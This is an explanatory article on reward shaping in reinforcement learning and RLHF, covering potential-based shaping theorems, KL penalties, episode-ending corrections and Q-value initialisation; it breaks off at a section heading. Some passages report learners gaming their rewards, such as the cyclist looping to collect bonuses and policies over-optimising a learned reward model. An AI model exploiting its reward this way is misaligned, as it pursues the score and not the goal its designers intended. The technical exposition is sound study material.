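# Reward shaping in learning from feedback: its guarantees, limits and measured speed-ups

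## Rewards, learned feedback and the purpose of shaping

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A designer adds an auxiliary reward during training so that the program reaches good behaviour sooner, but still judges it by the original reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to Skinner's work on operant conditioning in the 1930s and to attempts in the 1990s to train physical robots. Developers have since applied it to language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a model on people's judgements of its answers. In RLHF the original reward is itself the output of a trained model, so it can be wrong, and it can change during training.

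### States, actions and returns

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

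Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. Suppose, for simplicity, that the room warms by one degree in each step with the heater on and cools by one degree in each step with it off, and that the reward depends on the temperature after the step. A sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

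The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one complete run of the task. The part from step $t$ onward is the return-to-go:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Starting at 65°, the policy earns nothing for two steps and then 1 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.9 that comes to 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. This number is the value of the state under the policy, $V^\pi(65)$: the return to expect from there on. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ first and following the policy from then on. Switching the heater off at 65° lets the room fall to 64° and delays the first reward by two steps, so its action value is about 6.56. The advantage is the difference,

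$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

here about −1.54. It measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and there can be more than one. At exactly 70°, for example, turning the heater on or off is equally good, since 69° and 71° both earn the full reward. So results about whether a changed reward preserves the best behaviour usually concern the set of optimal policies rather than a single one.

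### One score at the end

The thermostat's reward is dense because, once the room is warm, each step gives the learner a number that reflects its recent actions. A sparse version would give a reward of 1 at midnight if the room had been comfortable for most of the day. The goal is much the same, but the learner now faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of several hundred switching actions led to the reward.

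Language models usually train with sparse rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as giving every token (a word or piece of a word) zero reward until the response ends, followed by a single score. Nearly all training frameworks also set the discount factor γ to 1, so the return-to-go is the same from every token. If a 300-token answer scores badly because of a mistake at token 40, the return is still the same at tokens 39, 40 and 200. The learner can isolate the mistake only by comparing many answers.

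Discounting would not cure this. With γ = 0.99, the first of 300 tokens would get about 5% of the final score, whatever that token contributed. Yang and colleagues point out that discounting also creates a preference for shorter responses. (That holds for positive scores. A response with a negative score would gain by running on.)

Long tasks also make it hard to find any success to learn from. If a model gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time, it completes 20 steps without error in about 36% of attempts and 100 steps in about 0.6%. For the 100-step calculation, a reward for correct final answers is almost always zero.

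Denser signals are therefore appealing, but they have drawbacks. Yang and colleagues argue that accurate step-level rewards require expertise and careful annotation, and that each component added to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit. A sparse reward also leaves room for good solutions that its designer did not foresee.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF is used for tasks whose reward nobody can write down. People find it hard to define a helpful answer with a formula, but much easier to pick the better of two answers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of agents, mostly playing Atari games, and trained a reward predictor on those choices while the agents were still learning. Lambert treats this work as the field's main starting point. The three-stage recipe that became standard for language models came from InstructGPT, which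 OpenAI released in 2022.

Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then collect comparisons, in which a judge sees a prompt $x$ and chooses between two responses, and train a reward model on the choices. In the last stage, the language model, now the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. In Lambert's account, InstructGPT used about 10,000 example answers in the first stage, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts in the last stage.

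The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are each preferred with probability one half. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, so the loss is far larger when the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one than when it scores it slightly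 above.

The formula does not fix a zero point for the scores. Adding the same constant to both responses' scores changes no probability, and the constant can differ between prompts because both responses answer the same prompt. A score of 3 on one question and 1 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer was better.

Left to maximise the score freely, the policy can drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (usually the model from the first stage):

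$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty, which many implementations add to the reward token by token. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a formula in which each token $a_t$ receives $-\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$ and the last token also receives the reward model's score. This provides a reward at every step, and Lambert calls the combination a "shaped reward", but the penalty differs from shaping in the strict sense because it is meant to change which policy is best, by pulling the optimum towards the reference model.

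Most algorithms for the last stage are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower that of actions with negative advantage. They estimate the advantage by subtracting a baseline from the observed return. Any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, and a good one makes the updates much less noisy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns its baseline with a second network, the critic, which estimates the value at every token, so different tokens in one response can have different advantages. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to one prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give advantages of 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5 before any rescaling. Every token in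 a response typically gets the same advantage. Yang and colleagues attribute the current dominance of critic-free methods like this to the ease of sampling many responses and to the memory that a full-sized critic needs.

If an algorithm sums the per-token rewards of a response into one number before it computes the advantage, it discards the timing of any intermediate rewards.

### A response as one choice or many

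There are two ways to describe text generation as a decision process. In the one-choice view, known as a contextual bandit, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, after which the episode ends. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), RLHF takes this form because the discount factor is 1 and one score covers the full sequence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this view is attractive because the learner has no environment dynamics to explore.

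In the token-by-token view, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) applies the Bradley–Terry model in this setting by treating the two responses as two sequences of states and actions, each with a total reward. But comparisons of whole responses constrain only those totals. A reward model could put the entire score on the last token or spread it evenly across the tokens, and both would fit the same human choices equally well. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) nonetheless argues for defining rewards on tokens, because treating the whole response as one choice leaves out the order in which a model produces its text.

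The guarantees for shaping depend on whether a response is treated as one choice or as a sequence of token choices. With one choice there are no intermediate states, so any bonus changes the score of a complete response. A bonus that is equal for all responses to a prompt does no harm, but it also doesn't help the learner tell them apart. If the bonus varies, it may raise a worse response above the best one. A KL penalty makes the condition stricter, because the optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and any bonus that differs between two possible responses to the same prompt changes their relative probabilities. With many choices, a penalty at a later token can cancel an earlier bonus, which leaves every response's total unchanged and still gives the learner information earlier.

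### Adding, replacing and redistributing

People use "shaping" for three operations with quite different consequences. Suppose a reward model gives a four-token response a score of 1.

| What the learner receives | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After adding a bonus for token 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| After replacing the score with another model's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
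| After redistributing the score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

In the strict sense, reward shaping means adding an auxiliary reward $F$ to the base reward $R$. The learner trains on $R + F$, and the designer evaluates it on $R$ alone. Bahrpeyma reserves the term for this case because the standard theorems apply to it directly.

Replacement substitutes a new reward for the original. RLHF as a whole does this, using a learned score in place of a goal that nobody could specify. There may be no original reward to compare against, in which case a claim that the best policy is unchanged needs a separate argument connecting the new reward to the goal. Shaping in RLHF usually adds a term to the learned score, so any guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy applies only to the policy that is best under that score.

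Redistribution splits the existing score over tokens or steps and keeps the total, as in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Bahrpeyma puts redistribution in a separate class from shaping, but this classification comes from a single-author preprint and is not settled terminology. The two are also more similar than they look, since the last row of the table equals the base reward plus the sequence 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, −0.7, which sums to zero.

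Researchers working on language models use "reward shaping" even more loosely. Yang and colleagues count penalties for long answers and bonuses for correct formatting as shaping. Developers often want short answers or correct formatting for their own sake, and in that case they intend the penalty or bonus to change which policy is best.

Bahrpeyma organises the theory of additions in the strict sense around two questions, which suit the experiments equally well. One is whether the best policy stays the same. Randløv and Alstrøm found in 1998 that it may not. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. The best-known safeguard builds the addition from differences in a potential, $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where Φ assigns a number to each state. In RLHF, even a perfect safeguard preserves only the optimum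 of the learned score. That score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimisation.

The other question is whether shaping speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma finds established results, under stated conditions, on whether shaping preserves the best policy, but much more limited theory on speed. An added reward can leave the best policy unchanged and still be useless, as a bonus of zero everywhere is. Measuring a speed-up also requires specifying the performance level to reach, how to measure it, and whether to count training steps, sampled responses or computing time.

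## The guarantee for a fixed reward

The simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles had to stay upright and reach a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It therefore received a reward on part of every circle and no penalty on the rest, and it stayed within 20 to 50 metres of its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short track on which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back give a total reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating these two steps and never reaching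 the goal.

### A bonus for half a loop

The problem remains when rewards are discounted. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the learner starts in state $s_0$, where its only move is to $s_1$. From $s_1$ it can either go back to $s_0$ or move to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other moves give no reward. The direct route reaches the goal on the second step, so its discounted return is 0.9 × 10 = 9, while looping forever has a return of 0.

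A designer now adds a bonus of 3 for every move from $s_0$ to $s_1$, hoping to encourage progress. The direct route becomes worth 3 + 9 = 12. A learner that loops collects 3 on every second step, which comes to

$$3 + 0.81\cdot 3 + 0.81^2\cdot 3 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-0.81} \approx 15.8.$$

The best policy is now to avoid the goal for ever.

The designer can fix this by penalizing the learner for leaving $s_1$. To do so, the designer sets the potential to Φ($s_1$) = 3, with Φ = 0 at $s_0$ and at the goal, and adds $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move.

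| Move | Base reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0 \to s_1$ | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| $s_1 \to s_0$ | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |
| $s_1 \to$ goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 7 |

The direct route is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9. A lap is worth 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0, so looping is worth 0 again. The learner still gets an immediate 2.7 for its first step towards the goal, whereas the base reward gave it nothing for that step.

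The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but the repair fails without it. With the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), the learner gains Φ($s_1$) on entering $s_1$ and loses it one step later, when it counts for only 90% as much. The learner therefore keeps a tenth of the potential on every lap. If Φ($s_1$) is 30, it keeps 3 per lap, so looping is worth about 15.8, while the direct route is worth 30 + 0.9 × (10 − 30) = 12. The earlier bonus, which had no deduction for leaving $s_1$, produced the same values.

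### The theorem and its proof

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that if a shaping reward $F$ equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$, then $R + F$ has the same set of optimal policies as $R$ in every Markov decision process. They also proved that if no such $\Phi$ exists, then in some environments a learner that optimises $R + F$ perfectly ends up with a policy that is suboptimal under $R$. Both results assume that $\Phi$ stays fixed throughout training, and neither concerns how quickly the learner improves.

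Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that potential-based shaping is safe. Take any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards along it. The first three terms are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

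$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policies are still the best.

The argument works from any state, not only the first. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the consequences for an arbitrary policy π:

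$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'_\pi(s,a) = A_\pi(s,a).$$

In the loop, a learner at $s_1$ that acts optimally afterwards can get 10 by moving to the goal or 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 by going back first. Shaping lowers both values by 3, to 7 and 5.1, so moving to the goal is still better by 1.9.

The proof never uses the transition probabilities, so a designer can apply potential-based shaping without knowing how the environment works. The guarantee holds even if Φ is badly chosen. Jenner and colleagues explain that the word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends on the start and end points but not on the path.

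### What necessity means

Under the converse half of the theorem, other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular problem. In the loop, an uncharged bonus of $b$ makes looping worth $b/0.19$ and the direct route worth $b + 9$, so the direct route remains best as long as $b$ is below about 2.1. A bonus of 2 instead of 3 would have kept the direct route best, with a value of 11 against 10.5 for looping. But if the reward at the goal were 9 instead of 10, the direct route would be worth only 10.1, and the same bonus of 2 would make looping better.

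So a bonus must be a difference of potentials only if the guarantee has to hold in every environment. Any other bonus misleads the learner under some combination of transitions and base reward. Ng and colleagues include this qualification in their abstract, writing that other changes may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

Suppose a designer knows which transitions are impossible (no diagonal moves on a grid, for example) but knows neither the probabilities of the remaining ones nor the base reward. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is still the only addition that is always safe, provided that the environment has what they call distinguishing actions. This means that wherever two different next states are possible, one action can lead to the first and a different action to the second, so the learner can choose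 between them in at least some of the environments consistent with the designer's knowledge. Without that condition, a bonus might be harmless because it rewards an outcome that no learner could make more or less likely. Text generation satisfies the condition because each token leads to a different text.

The designer who set a bonus of 2 therefore needed to know the reward for reaching the goal as well as the map of the environment. In RLHF, the corresponding quantity is the gap between the reward model's scores for good and bad responses. This gap varies between prompts, and nobody knows it in advance for responses the policy has not yet written, so choosing a harmless size for an uncharged bonus would involve a lot of guesswork.

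### Episodes that end

The proof relied on the leftover $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishing, but in practice most training episodes stop after a finite number of steps, so the leftover can remain and change which choice is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a learner in a state with potential 0 chooses between two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first gives a total of 1000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 900 and 109.

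This does not contradict the theorem, in which an ending is a state that leads back to itself for ever. At γ = 0.9, each step spent in the ending with potential 1000 brings a shaping reward of 900 − 1000 = −100. The first of these penalties comes one step after the learner enters, so their total, discounted to the moment of the choice, is −90 − 81 − … = −900, which exactly cancels the 900 gained by entering. If training stops as the learner arrives, it keeps the gain without receiving the penalties.

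Grześ fixes this by setting Φ to zero at whatever state the episode stops in. The last transition then cancels the accumulated potential, and the two endings are worth 0 and 100 again. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last transition, but he points out that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the two endings can also have unequal potentials. A state where a time limit cuts off the episode also counts as an ending, but it can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

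The harm from an uncorrected leftover depends on the discount factor and the length of the episode. The proof in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) compares two policies over a horizon of $H$ steps. The better policy still ranks higher as long as its lead in expected return exceeds what the other policy gains from the leftover $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$. If potentials lie between 0 and some maximum, that gain is at most $\gamma^H$ times the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the factor $\gamma^H$ is about 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, the factor stays at 1 however long the episode is.

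In RLHF, the potential of a finished answer can therefore change which answer the learner prefers. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt at 0.8 and 0.6, and a designer adds a potential that rates the text written so far, starting from 0 at the prompt. If the finished answers have potentials of 0.1 and 0.5, the learner receives totals of 0.9 and 1.1 and learns to prefer the worse answer. Setting the potential to zero once the answer is complete restores the totals to 0.8 and 0.6, and the learner still gets the intermediate signals.

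A constant bonus on every step fails for a related reason in tasks that end. In an endless task with γ below 1, adding $c$ to every reward is potential-based shaping with Φ equal to $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so it does not change which policies are best. In a task that ends, this potential is not zero at the end, and a positive $c$ favours longer episodes. For a language model with γ = 1, a bonus of 0.01 per token gives a 300-token answer 2 more reward than a 100-token answer, which could easily outweigh a difference in quality.

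### The order of all policies

Learners rarely reach an exact optimum, so a guarantee that covered only optimal policies would be of limited use. Fortunately, the telescoping sum gives more than that. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy, averaged over the states in which episodes start. Shaping changes it to

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)],$$

and the amount subtracted is the same for every policy. If one policy is better than another by 0.4, it is still better by 0.4 after shaping. A policy that comes within 1% of the best possible return under $R$ might not be within 1% under the shaped reward, because the baseline has moved, but the absolute gap is the same.

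*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ(s) as a credit assigned to each state, which is subtracted from the return of every trajectory that starts there. The paper also proves the converse, that if two reward functions give returns that differ only by a constant for each starting state, one is a potential-based shaping of the other.

Preserving the order of policies is particularly useful when the policy is a neural network. A network of limited size cannot represent every mapping from states to actions, so it may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Because shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, the best policy that the network can represent also stays the same. A change to the reward that preserved only the overall optimum would not guarantee this.

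### Adding a KL penalty

Shaping also preserves the optimal policy in RLHF, which maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy and the reference model but not on the reward, so adding $F$ lowers the penalised objective by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$, for every policy. In language-model training, each prompt $x$ is a start state, and shaping adds the same constant, $-\Phi(x)$, to the score of every response to that prompt, so it does not change how the responses compare.

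Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result for a discounted task with a per-step penalty for departing from a reference policy. The optimal policy has the same form for single actions as it has for whole responses:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

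where $Q^*$ now takes account of future penalties as well as future rewards. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state $s$, and the subtraction cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. For example, take two tokens that the reference model considers equally likely, with values of 2 and 1, and let β = 1. The optimal policy chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. If shaping lowers the values to −1 and −2, the probabilities are still 73% and 27%.

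Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best when there is no penalty. With a penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. If the two tokens above end the response, doubling the reward changes their values to 4 and 2 and their probabilities to 88% and 12%. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in the closely related case where the learner gets a bonus for randomness, scaling the reward up makes the optimal policy less random and scaling it down makes it more random.

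### Other changes that preserve the best policy

Potential-based shaping needs no knowledge of the environment. For a single known environment, more changes to the reward are safe, and Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which ones.

They call one of these S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. It changes how a reward depends on a random outcome while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, giving a reward of 4 in the first and 0 in the second is equivalent, on average, to giving 2 in both. But if the probability of the first state rose to 90%, the average reward would be 3.6 under the first scheme and still 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that S′-redistribution can make a learned reward essentially arbitrary in a new environment with different transitions.

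The broadest class contains every change that keeps the set of optimal policies the same. A new reward $R_2$ belongs to it if there is a function Ψ, which plays the role of the new optimal value, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ was optimal under the old reward. The loop with an uncharged bonus of 2 passes this test. Setting Ψ($s_1$) = 10 and Ψ($s_0$) = 2 + 9 = 11 gives equality for the moves towards the goal, and going back from $s_1$ is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which is below 10. With a bonus of 3, Ψ($s_0$) would have to be 12, and going back would be worth 10.8.

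The same condition allows a reward of 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action. This would be an excellent training signal, but specifying it requires already knowing which actions are optimal. The broad class is useful for checking a proposed reward in an environment that someone has already analysed, but much less useful for designing a reward.

Skalse and colleagues also consider transformations that preserve the order of the individual rewards and keep zero at zero, such as taking the square root of every positive reward. These can change which behaviour is best. Given a choice between a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 12 or 0, a learner should gamble, since the gamble averages 6. After taking square roots, the guaranteed reward is worth 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.73, so the learner should no longer gamble.

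Skalse and colleagues left open which changes to a reward preserve the order of all policies, not only which policies are best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) answers this with a result it credits to a 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate. Two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

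| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Order of all policies | Optimum under a KL penalty | Knowledge of the environment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Same | None |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Same | Same | Can differ | None |
| S′-redistribution | Same | Same | Same | Transition probabilities |
| Other changes that pass the Ψ test | Same | Can differ | Can differ | Transition probabilities and optimal actions |
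| Order-preserving change to each reward | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ | Not safe in general |

The column for the KL penalty follows from another theorem by Skalse and colleagues, who prove that when the learner gets a bonus for randomness, only potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution preserve the optimal policy. A KL penalty is the same bonus plus a fixed term that depends on the reference model, so the theorem also applies to it if the reference model gives every action a nonzero probability. Adamczyk and colleagues state that any addition that preserves the optimum must be potential-based. This is slightly too strong when transitions are random, because S′-redistribution also preserves the optimum.

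In text generation, the chosen token fully determines the next state, so there is nothing to redistribute. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only safe addition, and for finite responses with γ = 1 this can be shown directly. Under a KL penalty, any difference in total bonus between two responses shifts their relative probabilities, so an addition is safe only if it sums to the same constant $C$ for every possible response to a prompt. We can then define the potential of a partial response as the sum of the additions so far, minus $C$. The differences between successive potentials are exactly the additions, and the potential is zero at the end of the response, as Grześ requires.

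The necessity half of the 1999 theorem becomes stricter for language models trained with a KL penalty. In the loop, an uncharged bonus of 2 did no harm because it was too small to change which route was best. Under a KL penalty, any bonus given to only some responses to a prompt changes how likely the optimal policy is to produce them. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.2 makes those responses $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the rest.

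## What the theory says about speed

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of finished policies. The guarantee doesn't cover how a learner gets from a poor policy to the best one, or how long that takes. For example, if a potential Φ increases towards the goal, shaping with Φ rewards steps towards the goal and shaping with −Φ rewards steps away from it, yet both preserve the optimal policy.

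Many rewards induce the same best behaviour, but some lead to faster learning. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) recommend rewards with a large action gap, meaning that the best action in a state is worth much more than the alternatives, and a short horizon, so that the learner need not look far ahead. Potential-based shaping cannot widen the action gap, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Any speed-up from shaping must come from giving the learner information earlier or giving it better initial estimates, and for one common family of algorithms these are equivalent.

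### Shaping as a starting guess

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it shifts one entry part of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, and the expression in brackets is the error. The target contains another entry of the same table, so the algorithm updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping.

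Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to every initial Q-value. For example, suppose a learner with the shaped reward and a learner with the raised initial Q-values each step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and back in the two-state loop of the previous section, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ($s_1$) = 3 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

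| | Shaped reward, entries start at 0 | Base reward, entries start at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Error for $s_0 \to s_1$ | 2.7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.7 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| Entry for $s_0 \to s_1$ afterwards | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Error for $s_1 \to s_0$ | −3 + 0.9 × 1.35 − 0 = −1.785 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.35 − 3 = −1.785 |
| Entry for $s_1 \to s_0$ afterwards | −0.89 | 2.11 |
| Entry for $s_1 \to$ goal, not yet tried | 0 | 3 |

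Both learners now value moving to the goal 0.89 more than going back, although neither has reached the goal. An unshaped learner whose table started at zero would still have zeros everywhere. The general proof uses induction and follows the same pattern. If the two tables differ by Φ(s) before an update, the next state's potential enters one learner's error through $F$ and the other's through its table, so the errors are equal and the difference stays at Φ(s).

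The equivalence has two conditions. First, the learner must choose actions using only the differences between entries in a state. Three common rules meet this condition: taking the highest entry, taking it most of the time and acting at random otherwise (ε-greedy), and the usual softmax rule. Choosing actions in proportion to their entries does not, since the goal would get 59% of the choices in the right-hand column, while the 0 and −0.89 in the left would give no sensible probabilities. Second, the proof assumes a table, in which each update changes one entry. Wiewiora extends the result to related table-based methods, but in a neural network an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and nobody can set the starting values state by state.

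Where the conditions hold, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it is only as good as the guess it encodes, and a small error in the guess can greatly slow learning. If the potential is 1 at $s_0$ and 0 at $s_1$, leaving the start adds a reward of $-1$ and returning to it adds 0.9. By the equivalence, the shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one whose entry for leaving $s_0$ begins at 1. At $s_1$ the two moves tie at 0. If the learner goes back first, the entry for going back rises to 0.225 while the entry for the goal stays at 0. The entries around the loop then shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, so a learner that always takes the highest entry never finds the goal. One that acts at random 5% of the time picks the goal on 2.5% of its visits to $s_1$, an average wait of 40 visits. Without shaping, the tie would have lasted, and a learner that broke ties at random would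 have needed two visits on average.

Wiewiora, drawing on earlier work by Koenig and Simmons, explains that if entries start below their true values, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the environment has no randomness, that time grows only polynomially. This is because trying an overrated action lowers its estimated value, so the learner moves on to untried ones, whereas trying an underrated action raises its estimated value, so the learner repeats it.

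### The ideal potential

The best guess is the truth. With Φ equal to the optimal value $V^*$, the expected shaped reward for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. In the loop, $V^*(s_0) = 9$ and $V^*(s_1) = 10$, so both moves towards the goal have a shaped reward of 0 and going back has −1.9. A learner that cared only about the next reward would act perfectly. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, conclude that this potential is optimal for credit assignment, because the learner can reject an action at once without worrying that it might pay off later. When outcomes are random, only the average reward has this property, and the learner still needs repeated tries.

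But anyone who knows $V^*$ has nearly solved the task. Zou and colleagues approximate it by first training on a family of similar tasks, which moves part of the learning to an earlier stage.

Even using the exact $V^*$ as the potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this with Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. When all Q-values started at 0, the learner found the route quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle. When they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

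Their explanation compares the first update with the starting value. If every entry starts at $q$, trying an action raises its entry only when the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)q$. At γ = 0.95 and $q$ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. No action has an expected shaped reward above 0, so even the right action falls below its untried neighbours and the learner has to work through all of them, several times over. At $q$ = −1 the threshold is −0.05, and mildly bad actions clear it, so the learner settles on whichever it tried first. The best start lies just below zero, where right actions rise and wrong ones fall. (The paper gives the value that worked best as 0.01, but describes it as pessimistic about the optimal actions, which would fit −0.01.)

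### A shorter reward horizon

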